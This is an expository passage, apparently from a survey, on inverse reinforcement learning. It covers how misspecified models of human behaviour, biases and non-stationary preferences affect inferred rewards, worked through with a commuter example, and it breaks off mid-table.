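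On average, learning the biases worked better than assuming either standard model. But when the demonstrators had no noise, an exact planner scored 96 percent, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. The network's approximate planning lowered its score more than learning the biases raised it, and Shah and colleagues concluded that the method was not yet practical. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner did far worse than the networks that learned the biases, so which method does better depends heavily on how people err.

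The randomly initialised network shows why a normative assumption is necessary. It correctly predicted 72 percent of an optimal demonstrator's actions in new grids, against at most 64 percent for the other methods, but the reward it inferred was almost useless. As Christiano had warned, the method that predicted actions best was not the best at inferring what the demonstrator wanted.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility result and do without the planner. They train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples in which both are known. They prove that with enough data this approaches the best possible estimate, even if nobody can describe the biases. The method came close to the maximum score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark, and it also worked on robotics tasks with very poor demonstrations. However, the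 demonstrators must behave the same way in training and in use, and someone must supply the true rewards for training. An experimenter can do this for a robot arm that has to reach a target, but would already need to know what the smoker wants to label the smoker's behaviour.

Several imperfect demonstrators can also reveal more about a reward function than one can. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) finds the set of reward functions that fits each demonstrator, given how far that person falls short of optimal, and keeps only the functions that appear in every set. This avoids a probabilistic model of errors but still requires an assumption about how imperfect each person is. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study errors that shrink with practice. Most work stays closer to the standard model,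 and Rawat and Rust's August 2026 survey still describes both economists and IRL researchers as assuming that people are rational when they infer preferences.

### Mistakes as evidence

If the observer knows how a person errs, the errors can show how strong a preference is, as they did for the commuter. Suppose a person chooses between a positive reward $\theta$ and nothing. A perfectly rational person always takes the reward, whatever its size, while a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ takes it 73 percent of the time if $\theta$ is 1, 88 percent if it is 2 and 95 percent if it is 3. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) use this example in *Human irrationality* to prove that Boltzmann-rational choices can identify the reward completely where rational choices give no information about it.

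Chan and colleagues then tested whether systematic biases can help in the same way. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, each by changing one part of the recursion for the optimal value. An optimistic person, for example, overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a short-sighted one looks only a few steps ahead. The first environments were random MDPs with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. With 30 steps of behaviour, seven of the eight biases revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did when each was set to its most informative strength. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones, so the result shows that errors can be informative, not that they usually are.

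In a driving simulation, a driver wanted to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The observer had to work out which of four possible weights the driver placed on keeping to a target speed. The planning horizon is the number of steps the driver looked ahead. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the observer finally gave to the true weight.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Equivalent probability of the true weight |
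|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 25% |

A blind guess among four weights would also be right 25 percent of the time, so the most far-sighted driver's behaviour revealed almost nothing about the weight. That driver merged between the two cars whatever the weight was. The short-sighted drivers did the same when they cared little about speed, but when they cared a lot, they left the road to overtake the car in front. A second algorithm, which returned a single estimate of the reward, also did much better with the short-sighted drivers, though the experimenters had started its search from the true weights.

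Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. But all their demonstrators were simulated, and in these tests the observer was given each one's exact bias. When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality instead, the inferred reward could be worse than a guess from the prior alone.

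## How far off is the reward when the model of the person is wrong?

Nobody has a perfect model of how people act, so every use of IRL on people involves some misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and how the demonstrator acts. If small mismatches cause only small errors in the inferred reward, improving the model will steadily improve the reward. But if a tiny mismatch can reverse the reward, even a very accurate model may be inadequate.

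### Good predictions from a wrong reward

Developers can compare a model's predictions with what people do, but they can't check the inferred reward this way because nobody observes it directly. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans argue that a model can therefore predict actions well and still be wrong about what people value. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly, while one that has the goal right but misjudges two days for an unrelated reason predicts only 98. A developer who picks the model with the better predictions gets the wrong reward, and finds out only when a shortcut to the goal appears and the person takes it.

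Closer observation might reveal a person's goal, since someone revising for an exam skips the chapters that aren't on the syllabus. Steinhardt and Evans think this objection is reasonable, but warn that a more realistic model does not always predict better. For example, linguistic theory suggests that sentences have a tree structure, yet the language models that best predicted the next word mostly treated text as a plain sequence.

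Long-term plans are especially hard to infer from the available data. Many internet services have short records of a large number of people, and even a long record of one person covers only what they do online. A website may log a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the internship that follows. Two people who act differently in such data may have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan.

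Mistaken beliefs and memory lapses cause similar errors. An algorithm that doesn't allow for forgetting might infer that someone who keeps resetting a password wants to reset it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* describes a test with simulated drivers who may fail to notice patches of ice. The IRL model assumes that drivers notice everything, but it can include a bonus for driving over ice in the reward it infers, so it could mistake an inattentive driver for one who likes ice.

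Steinhardt and Evans also simulated procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. The work carries a penalty of 1, and finishing earns her a reward $R$ that shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. An optimal person would write the paper on the first day or not at all. After Alice had put it off for six days, an algorithm that modelled her as optimal apart from random slips assigned a very high probability to $R$ being smaller than the penalty. When she wrote the paper on the last day, its estimate returned almost to where it had started, because it now attributed all her behaviour to noise. An algorithm that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to $R$ being smaller than the penalty.

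In a simple version, the reward arrives one day after the work, and any reward or effort $d$ days away is weighted by $1/(1+d)$. Working today is worth $-1 + R/2$ to Alice, while working tomorrow is worth $-1/2 + R/3$, so she prefers tomorrow whenever $R$ is below 3. On the last day, when she can't put it off again, she works if $R$ is above 2. Someone who delays until the last day and then does the work therefore values the paper at two to three times the effort of writing it.

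A model can predict a smoker's behaviour correctly and still be wrong about whether he values smoking. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, so the theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly even in hypothetical situations. Some researchers have suggested relying instead on what people choose after long reflection, but Steinhardt and Evans say it is still difficult to turn this idea into a practical and safe algorithm.

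### Options the person did not have

An observer can also be wrong about what the person was able to do. If the observer thinks the person could have taken an action that was impossible, the person may seem to have a strong wish to avoid it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). A robot that learns from a demonstration or a correction treats it as roughly the best option in a choice set, the set of things the person could have done. The robot has to guess what was in that set, and Freedman and colleagues found that some wrong guesses make no difference on average, while others can lead the robot to believe the opposite of what it should.

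Suppose roadworks close the commuter's scenic route on 60 of 100 mornings, and the commuter takes it on 73 percent of the other 40, or about 29 times. An observer who doesn't know about the roadworks sees 29 scenic trips and 71 fast ones, and infers that the difference in reward between the scenic and fast routes is $\ln(0.29/0.71) \approx -0.9$. The true difference is 1, so the observer infers a preference of about the right strength, but for the wrong route.

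Now suppose the scenic route is always open, but the commuter sometimes cycles. An observer who sees only the car trips and doesn't know about the bicycle still infers the right difference in reward between the two roads, because under the Boltzmann model an extra option doesn't change the ratio of scenic trips to fast ones.

### Errors that the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. Let $f$ be the behavioural model that the algorithm assumes, and $g$ the way the person really acts. Both turn a reward function into a policy. The person has the true reward $R^*$, so the observer sees the policy $g(R^*)$, and the algorithm returns some reward function $R_H$ that would explain it:

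$$f(R_H) = g(R^*).$$

The model is robust to the error if every such $R_H$ is equivalent to $R^*$. Equivalence can mean that the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order or, in a weaker sense, only that they have the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate also require that the person never behaves in a way the assumed model rules out, and that the inferred reward would be equivalent to $R^*$ if the model were correct.

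The optimality model tolerates no error in either sense. It fails in the stronger sense because it usually leaves the ranking of policies undetermined even when the person is optimal. For the weaker sense, suppose the model assumes that the person chooses evenly among all the optimal actions. If $R_H$ and $R^*$ share the same optimal policies, the model predicts the same behaviour for both, so $f(R_H) = f(R^*)$. But $f(R_H)$ also equals the person's real behaviour, $g(R^*)$, so $g(R^*) = f(R^*)$. If this holds for every possible true reward, $g$ and $f$ are identical, which means the model of the person was correct.

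The Boltzmann model gives the right ranking of policies only if nothing but the rationality parameter $\beta$ is wrong. Changing $\beta$ has the same effect on behaviour as rescaling the reward, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Any other change to the reward that affects Boltzmann-rational behaviour also changes the ranking. For the commuter, assuming $\beta = 2$ instead of 1 halved the inferred difference but kept its sign. The maximum causal entropy model likewise gives the right ranking only if nothing but the weight $\alpha$ is wrong. Villin and colleagues use the same equivalence between randomness and scale to treat an expert who is more or less random than expected as one with a rescaled reward.

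The error in $\beta$ may depend on the person's reward function, but it must be the same in every state. Suppose the commuter chooses between a scenic and a fast route both to work and home, and is alert in the morning ($\beta = 2$) but tired in the evening ($\beta = 0.5$). The scenic route is worth 1 more than the fast one in the morning and 1.5 more in the evening, so the commuter takes it on 88 percent of mornings and 68 percent of evenings. An observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ infers that it is worth 2 more in the morning and 0.75 more in the evening. The observer correctly concludes that the best plan is to take the scenic route both times. But if the commuter could take it only once a day, the observer would wrongly recommend the morning, because the scenic route's true advantage is larger in the evening.

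Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model always recovers the right optimal policies if, in every state, every action has some chance of being taken and the actions the person takes most often are exactly the optimal ones. This condition allows for many kinds of carelessness, but it fails for anyone whose usual choice is a mistake, such as a smoker who would rather quit. It can also fail for a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, such as a traveller who usually takes the direct train for fear of missing a connection, even though another journey has a higher $Q^*$.

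### Errors about the environment and the discount factor

Under all three standard models, any error in the transition probabilities or the discount factor, however small, means that some reward functions that fit the behaviour will have the wrong optimal policies. There is also no guarantee that the inferred reward will be within a STARC distance of 0.5 from the true reward, on a scale where 1 means the opposite ranking of policies. These results follow from the theorems about transfer, because learning a reward with a wrong model of the environment is in effect learning it in a different environment.

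Take the commuter's bus, which is worth 5 on average against 6 for cycling, and suppose the observer believes that it is on time on 51 percent of mornings when the true figure is 50. A reward of −93 for arriving on time and 107 for arriving late fits the commuter's choices, because

$$0.51 \times (-93) + 0.49 \times 107 = 5.$$

At the true rate, these rewards make the bus worth 7, so a machine that used them would send the commuter to the bus stop. A sensible prior would exclude such extreme rewards, but less extreme ones can lead to the same error if the observer is more wrong about how often the bus is on time. If the observer believed the bus was on time on 90 percent of mornings, rewards of 4 for arriving on time and 14 for arriving late would fit, and would make the bus worth 9 at the true rate.

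An error in the discount factor can mislead an observer even when the numbers are ordinary. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.5 chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1.5 one step later, which the person values at 0.75. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9, and knows that the immediate reward is 1, infers that the later one is worth only 0.83, since $0.9 \times 0.83 \approx 0.75$. A machine that plans with 0.9 and the inferred reward will take the 1 now, but with the true reward it would wait, because $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising because researchers in reinforcement learning often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

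Restricting the reward to depend only on the state and the action rules out the bus example, because arriving late can no longer have its own reward. But transition probabilities also affect the value of later states, so even with this restriction, the Boltzmann model ranks policies correctly only if the error has the same effect on behaviour as a change in $\beta$. Skalse and Abate conclude that the restriction changes their overall results very little.

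### Small errors in the observed behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee a nearly correct reward, even if it always predicts nearly the right policy. A model is continuous if a small change in the reward makes only a small change in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. Under any such model, some pairs of reward functions have a STARC distance of 1 but produce arbitrarily similar policies.

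The proof uses reward functions that are close to zero. If the commuter values the scenic route 0.01 more than the fast one, the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ predicts that they take it on 50.25 percent of mornings. If they value it 0.01 less, the model predicts 49.75 percent. The preferences are opposite, but the observer would need about 40,000 mornings to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. A tiny error in the model could also hide the difference completely.

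Such weak preferences arguably matter little and could be excluded from the analysis. Skalse and Abate show that setting a minimum size for the reward function is not enough to do this, because one can add large shaping terms to a tiny reward without changing any choice. The Boltzmann model avoids the problem under a stronger assumption, that the person's preferences are neither extremely weak nor extremely strong once shaping and redistribution are removed. The upper limit is necessary because someone with very strong preferences almost never takes their second or third choice, so it is hard to tell from their behaviour which is which.

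### A limit on the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They represent the unknown reward by parameters $\theta$, and the algorithm picks the value $\tilde\theta$ that makes the observed actions most probable under its assumed model $\tilde\pi$. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance from the true parameters $\theta^*$. For the error in the model they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real policy $\pi^*$,

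$$D_{KL}(\pi^* \| \tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)},$$

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the model gives less probability to what the person actually does.

Their first, negative result is that when actions can vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, then for any data and any assumed model, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts in every state and still have a very different reward from the inferred one. In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ determines whether low or high numbers earn more. The person prefers low numbers but also favours a tiny interval around 1, which makes choices there a billion times more likely. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the person still picks from it less than once in a thousand choices, so the model is nearly right.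 But if the observer's only data point is 1, the algorithm infers a preference for high numbers.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to sit exactly where the data fall. Their second result assumes that the policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against $\theta$, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c > 0$. The average error then satisfies

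$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{KL}(\pi^* \| \tilde\pi)\right],$$

where the average on the right is over the states the person visits, with both policies evaluated at the true reward. With unlimited data, the reasoning is short. Under the assumed model, $\tilde\theta$ fits the behaviour better than $\theta^*$ does. Because of the curvature, the gain in fit is at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2$. But the gain can't exceed the KL divergence, because no policy fits the behaviour better than the person's own.

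If a commuter's true $\beta$ is 2 and the true difference in reward is 0.5, an observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ infers a difference of 1, so the squared error is 0.25. If the observer considers only differences between −1 and 1, $c$ is about 0.197 and the KL divergence is about 0.026, so the bound is 0.27. But if the observer considers differences from −10 to 10, $c$ falls below 0.00005 and the bound rises above 1,000, which is useless because the squared error can't exceed 400.

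Under strong log-concavity, an action can't become less likely as a reward rises and then more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Planning can violate this condition. Hong and colleagues give a small grid in which going up is best when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could infer a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

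### Tests with simulated and human errors

Hong and colleagues first tested the relationship on three grids of 8 by 4 squares. Each had a distant goal worth 3, a nearer waypoint worth 1, and lava that trapped the agent with no reward. Moves went in the wrong direction 30 percent of the time. The algorithm inferred the goal's value from among 64 candidates between 1 and 4, assuming the demonstrator was noisily optimal. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the risk of slipping and headed for the goal too readily, while others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in predicted behaviour, and small prediction errors did not produce large reward errors.

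They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, which had 32 possible values. One group of simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways, and another had not finished learning the game.

For a test with human data, the researchers recorded ten people playing and trained a neural network to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then changed the assumed model in steps from a near-optimal player to this network, and the inferred position became more accurate as the model improved. But the demonstrations came from the network rather than the ten players, so the final model was correct by construction. Each experiment also had only one unknown number to infer.

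### How both results can be true

Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the discount factor causes only a small error in predicted behaviour and therefore, under their condition, only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that an error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a large error in the reward. The results are compatible because they concern different sets of reward functions. If every transition can have its own reward, potential shaping changes the reward without changing the probability of any action. The log-probability is then flat in that direction, so $c$ is zero and there is no bound. If the reward function has only one unknown number, such as the position of a landing pad, shaping is usually impossible and $c$ can be positive.

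The two studies also measure error differently. Suppose one commuter values the scenic route 0.01 more than the fast one, and another values it 0.01 less. The squared distance between their rewards is only 0.0004, while the STARC distance is 1. The squared distance reflects how little a commuter would lose on each trip from a wrong recommendation, and the STARC distance reflects that the recommendation would be wrong every time. Skalse and Abate object to squared distance for the same reasons that led them to use the STARC distance. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and do not establish how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the first two limitations. They chose to compare parameters because nobody can limit the harm a small error might do without knowing where a machine will use the reward.

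Skalse and Abate's theorems show which errors are possible when the reward can be any function, while the experiments measured the errors caused by a few ordinary biases when the reward was very restricted. A developer who needs to infer only one or two reward weights in a well-understood environment has good reason to expect that a better model of people will give a more accurate reward. There is much less reason to expect this when the reward is a neural network that can assign any value to any transition, unless a prior or other data rule out the implausible rewards.

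Tasks with known rewards can also improve the model of the person. Schwarzer and colleagues call reward inference "highly brittle" when that model is wrong. They mention a 2017 study by Milliken and Hollinger that estimated people's skill at a driving task using the fact that hitting obstacles is undesirable. Like the methods that learn biases from such tasks, this approach helps only if people keep making the same errors.

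## What does it mean to assume that the reward is stationary?

Almost every method described so far assumes that the demonstrator wants the same thing throughout. Researchers call this stationarity, but they use the word for three different assumptions. *Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams* (Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) applies it to what the person wants. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) calls a demonstrator stationary if their policy does not change. Rawat and Rust write about stationary MDPs, in which neither the reward function nor the transition probabilities change over time.

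A policy can change while the reward function stays fixed. Suppose a commuter could spend 10 extra minutes one morning searching for a shortcut that would save 2 minutes on every later trip. The search is worthwhile with 40 mornings left in the job but not with 4, so someone who only wants to save time will act differently at the same junction on different dates. Learning has a similar effect. Giles and Chan mention a listener who can't know how much they enjoy a genre of music until they have tried it, and an image labeller who misunderstands the instructions at first.

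The reward can also change without the policy changing. If a perfectly consistent commuter's preference for the scenic route falls from 2 to 1, they still take it every morning. And the environment can change on its own, as when roadworks slow traffic on a road, whether or not the commuter has noticed.

### Where the assumptions enter

The recursion for the optimal action value $Q^*$ adds the reward for the current step to the value of the next state, and the same function $R$ determines both. The observer therefore assumes both that the reward will not change and that the demonstrator plans as if it will not.

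Suppose a season ticket for the scenic route costs 120 and covers 100 mornings, and a commuter values that route at 2 more per morning than the fast one. Ignoring discounting, the ticket is worth 200 to a commuter whose taste will last. A commuter who correctly expects to tire of the scenery after 50 mornings would get only 100 from it, and so would not buy it. An observer who assumes that the reward stays the same would conclude that this commuter values the scenic route at less than 1.2 more per morning than the fast one, which is wrong even for the first morning, when the difference is 2.

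A fixed reward leads to a fixed policy if the transition probabilities also stay fixed and the task has no end date. The agent then faces the same future from a given state whenever it reaches that state, so it doesn't need to know the time to act optimally. Gleave and Toyer note that with a finite horizon the policy may depend on the time step, as it did for the commuter with the shortcut.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the assumption openly. Their expert is not exploring, and follows a policy that depends neither on the time nor on what the expert did and saw earlier. This excludes learning, boredom and habit. It also lets them treat the observations as independent given the reward function, and multiply their probabilities. Rawat and Rust give the same kind of product for economic models. For the choices alone, it is

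$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i}\prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_{it} \mid s_{it}),$$

where $i$ runs over people and $t$ over time. The parameters $\theta$ have no subscript, so one reward function has to account for every choice by every person on every date.

Cao and colleagues make the same assumption when they estimate the policy by counting. They divide the number of times the agent took an action in a state by the number of times it was in that state, and estimate the transition probabilities in the same way. Both estimates become exact as the record grows without limit, provided that the policy and the transition probabilities don't change. But the longer a person's record is, the less likely it is that their tastes stayed the same throughout.

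The assumption that a person's reward function stays the same is more plausible when their behaviour is recorded over a short period. The Google Maps researchers used only two weeks of trips, but because those trips came from millions of travellers, they had to assume that all the travellers in a region shared one reward function.

### A commuter whose taste reverses

Suppose the commuter takes the scenic route on 44 of the first 50 mornings and on only 6 of the next 50. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the difference in reward between the scenic and fast routes is

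$$\ln\frac{44}{6} \approx 2 \quad \text{in the first period, and} \quad \ln\frac{6}{44} \approx -2 \quad \text{in the second.}$$

An observer who pools all 100 mornings sees 50 scenic trips and infers a difference of $\ln(50/50) = 0$. The commuter appears indifferent, although they had a strong preference every morning. The fitted model gives the scenic route a 50 percent probability each day, but the true probability was 88 percent at first and 12 percent later.

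More data, split evenly between the two periods, make the observer more confident in this answer. The usual 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −0.39 to 0.39 with 100 mornings, and from about −0.04 to 0.04 with 10,000. If the new taste lasts and the observer keeps watching, the estimate moves towards −2, but slowly. If 900 mornings at the new rate follow the first 100, it reaches only −1.67.

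The pooled estimate also depends on when the observer started and stopped watching. If the change had come after 70 mornings instead of 50, the record would contain about 65 scenic trips and the inferred difference would be 0.62. Under this model, pooling also makes a preference that varies in strength look weaker than it is on average. A commuter whose preference for the scenic route falls from 3 to 1 halfway through takes it on 84 percent of mornings overall, and the observer infers a difference of 1.67, not the average of 2.

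The record contains evidence of a change, but the method discards it. The method multiplies the probabilities of the individual choices, and a product is the same in any order, so shuffling the 100 mornings would give the same result. So would data from two commuters with opposite, constant tastes. Allowing a separate reward for each half would make the data more than 100 trillion times more probable, and having to search for the date of the change would hardly reduce that advantage.

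However, the observer can't use goodness of fit to decide how many changes to allow. Suppose each morning has its own reward difference, very large and positive if the commuter took the scenic route and very large and negative if not. The probability of the whole record is then close to 1, far higher than with two rewards. But this model has 100 parameters for 100 choices, and it predicts nothing about the next morning.

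### How a fixed reward helps to identify the reward

If the reward function can change, the observer loses information as well as simplicity. The formula that Cao and colleagues give for the rewards that fit a policy has a version for tasks that end after $T$ steps, in which the policy $\pi_t$ and the reward may both differ from step to step. With a known reward $g$ at the end, choose any numbers $v_t(s)$ with $v_T = g$, and set

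$$R_t(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + v_t(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{t+1}(s').$$

The resulting sequence of rewards reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. So for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, infinitely many reward sequences explain the behaviour, however erratically the policy changes.

On the map with 1,000 road segments and three turns at each, a trip of 100 steps has 300,000 unknown rewards if each step has its own reward function. The policy provides only 200,000 independent probabilities, so 100,000 rewards remain undetermined. A fixed reward function has only 3,000 unknown rewards, which must fit all 200,000 probabilities. As Cao and colleagues point out, usually no fixed reward function fits an arbitrary policy, so a policy can show that the assumption is false.

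A deadline with a known final reward reveals a fixed reward function up to an added constant only if the environment meets two conditions.

1. Full access: from the starting state, the agent has some chance of being in any given state when it makes its last choice.
2. Full action rank: for every possible sequence of actions, calculate the discounted time the agent can expect to spend in each state. These calculations must produce as many linearly independent lists of numbers as there are states.

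If the agent has full access but not full action rank, several fixed rewards still fit the behaviour. The commuter who alternates between home and work lacks full access, because only one of the two places is possible at each step. In a deterministic environment, both conditions hold if the agent can stay put in its starting state, can reach every state within $d$ moves, and has at least $d+1$ steps.

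In the two-state example, the agent starts in A and takes two steps. It earns 1 for each step it stays in A and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.9, $\alpha = 1$, and no further reward after the second step. The probability that it stays in A is 83 percent at the first step and, if it is still there, 73 percent at the second. The corresponding log odds are 1.56 and 1.

Nothing follows the second step, so the 1 is the difference in immediate reward between staying in A and leaving. If the reward is fixed, the same 1 applies at the first step, and the remaining 0.56 has to come from the future. Dividing by the discount factor gives 0.62 as the advantage of being in A, rather than B, with one step left. In B the agent chooses evenly at the second step, because staying and leaving both earn 0. The formula above then gives the difference between the reward for staying in A and the reward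 for staying in B:

$$0.62 + \ln 0.73 - \ln 0.50 \approx 1,$$

which is correct. If the reward can change between the steps, the 0.56 has another explanation. The agent may care nothing about the future and simply have liked A more at first, with a difference in reward of 1.56 that then fell to 1. The probabilities are identical, and no amount of data would show which explanation is right.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, write that when rewards change, ambiguity can arise "at every time step". They replace the assumption of a fixed reward with weaker ones, for example that the reward changes as rarely as the behaviour allows. An observer needs some assumption like this because the behaviour fits every reward sequence that the formula produces.

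Cao and colleagues' result also needs more data than the infinite case. Each step has its own policy, so a single long record is no use and the observer has to watch the agent restart many times. Telling 83 percent from 73 percent with reasonable reliability takes around 300 runs. The reward must also be the same in every run, so the observer still has to assume that it is stationary throughout the observation period.

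### Putting time, mood or history into the state

The standard reply is that a changing reward is really a fixed reward over a larger state. If the commuter's taste depends on the date, let the state be a pair, $(s, t)$, and define

$$R\big((s,t), a\big) = R_t(s,a).$$

The function on the left never changes. Mood, the weather or everything the person has done so far can be added as variables in the same way. The reply is mathematically correct, and adding a variable is good practice when it is in the data. The commuter who liked the scenic route except when late had a fixed reward function once lateness became a feature.

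If the state includes the date, though, no state ever occurs twice. The enlarged reward function has a separate entry for every morning, so it is equivalent to the model with 100 parameters. To predict anything, the observer must specify which dates share a reward, which is again a stationarity assumption.

The modeller can choose a variable coarser than the date, but the predictions depend on which one they choose. If the commuter's taste depends on the season, the scenic route will be popular again next spring. If it changed because they had a child who needs to be at nursery by eight, the route may stay unpopular for years. Both variables divide the 100 mornings in the same place and fit them equally well. For a spring morning one year later, the probability of the scenic route is 88 percent under the season model and 12 percent under the child model.

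A mood is harder still, because the observer can't see it. Rust's economic model includes hidden variables of this kind, shocks that only the person sees. Rawat and Rust explain that these are manageable because each shock adds to the reward of one action, and each period's new shocks depend only on the state that the observer can see. In this model, a bad mood on Monday therefore doesn't carry over to Tuesday. Such shocks can't explain the commuter's record. If the underlying difference in reward were 0 throughout, they would produce 44 or more scenic trips in the first 50 mornings only about once in 60 million tries. Some methods allow shocks to persist, but Rawat and Rust describe these methods as computationally burdensome, and the modeller still has to specify how the shocks persist.

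Enlarging the state also changes what the observer assumes about the person's foresight. In an MDP, the demonstrator knows how the state evolves and plans accordingly. Suppose each scenic trip is worth 2 today but makes later trips duller, reducing their total discounted reward by 1.5. A commuter who foresaw this would act on a difference of 0.5 and take the scenic route on 62 percent of mornings. One who did not would take it on 88 percent. An observer who included past trips in the state, knew about the reduction of 1.5 and assumed the commuter foresaw it would infer from the 88 percent that a scenic trip is worth 3.5 today. This inferred reward would be stationary but 1.5 too high.

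This may not matter much for prediction, as long as the enlarged model keeps predicting well. It matters more if a machine is going to act on the reward. The larger state can record that the commuter wanted one thing in March and another in June, but it doesn't determine which preference the machine should satisfy, especially if the machine caused the change.

### What a change in behaviour can mean

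The reward function may stay the same even when the observer knows that the behaviour has changed. Suppose the commuter loses 0.2 in reward for each extra minute of driving. At first they value the scenery at 4 and expect the scenic route to take 10 minutes longer than the fast one, so the scenic route's expected reward is higher by $4 - 0.2 \times 10 = 2$. This difference can then fall to −2 in several ways.

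| Explanation | Value of the scenery | Extra minutes the commuter expects | Actual extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New preference | 4, then 0 | 10 throughout | 10 throughout |
| New, false belief | 4 throughout | 10, then 30 | 10 throughout |
| Learning | 4 throughout | 10, then 30 | 30 throughout |
| Roadworks the observer has missed | 4 throughout | 10, then 30 | 10, then 30 |

In all four cases, the commuter takes the scenic route on 88 percent of mornings in the first period and 12 percent in the second. The reward function changed only for the commuter with a new preference, and the environment changed only for the one delayed by roadworks. A helpful machine would respond differently in each case. It would stop suggesting the scenic route to the commuter with a new preference, correct the false belief of the commuter who held one, and suggest the route again to the commuter delayed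 by roadworks once the road was clear. For the commuter who learned, it should treat the early trips as mistakes, even though the observer might have taken them as the clearest sign of what the person liked.

Traffic data would narrow this down. An observer who knew that the scenic route took 10 extra minutes throughout could rule out learning and roadworks. But the observer still couldn't tell a new preference from a false belief, since they differ only in what the commuter thinks and wants. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns when an observer has to infer the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs about transitions together. With 1,000 states and three actions, there are about 3 million unknowns, and the policy provides 2,000 numbers from which to infer them.

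Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. An observer who assumed this would rule out the false belief without evidence against it, and report a new preference. Rawat and Rust warn that IRL methods that need no model of the transitions implicitly assume rational expectations.

Beliefs can sometimes be inferred if the reward is not in doubt. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that a server wants to win the game, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some further restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they inferred servers' beliefs about their chances from where the servers aimed, and attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs. The commuter's reward, by contrast, is not known in advance.

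An experimenter could tell the commuter that the scenic route takes only 10 extra minutes and see whether they go back to it. If they do, a false belief is the likely explanation. If they don't, they may have a new preference, or they may not trust the information. These interpretations assume that the commuter's taste did not change between the conversation and the next drive.

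## Can a reward that changes over time be inferred?

An observer can infer a changing reward only by assuming something about how it changes. Take the commuter who chose the scenic route on 44 of the first 50 mornings and on 6 of the next 50. The log-likelihood of a model is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole record. Under the Boltzmann model, the best constant reward has a log-likelihood of

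$$100 \ln 0.5 \approx -69.3,$$

while separate rewards for the two halves reach

$$2\,(44 \ln 0.88 + 6 \ln 0.12) \approx -36.7.$$

Fitting a separate reward to every morning would bring the log-likelihood close to zero, its highest possible value, but would not help predict behaviour on later mornings. Extra changes never make the fit worse, so any useful method must discourage them, either with an explicit penalty or through its assumptions about how often rewards change.

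### The penalty on change

The simplest approach subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ for each change and picks the sequence of rewards with the highest

$$\text{log-likelihood} - \lambda \times \text{number of changes}.$$

If the commuter's 12 untypical trips are spread evenly over the record, there are three possible answers.

| Penalty per change | Changes inferred | Conclusion about the commuter |
|---|---|---|
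| Below about 1.5 | 25 | Their taste reversed for a day with every untypical trip |
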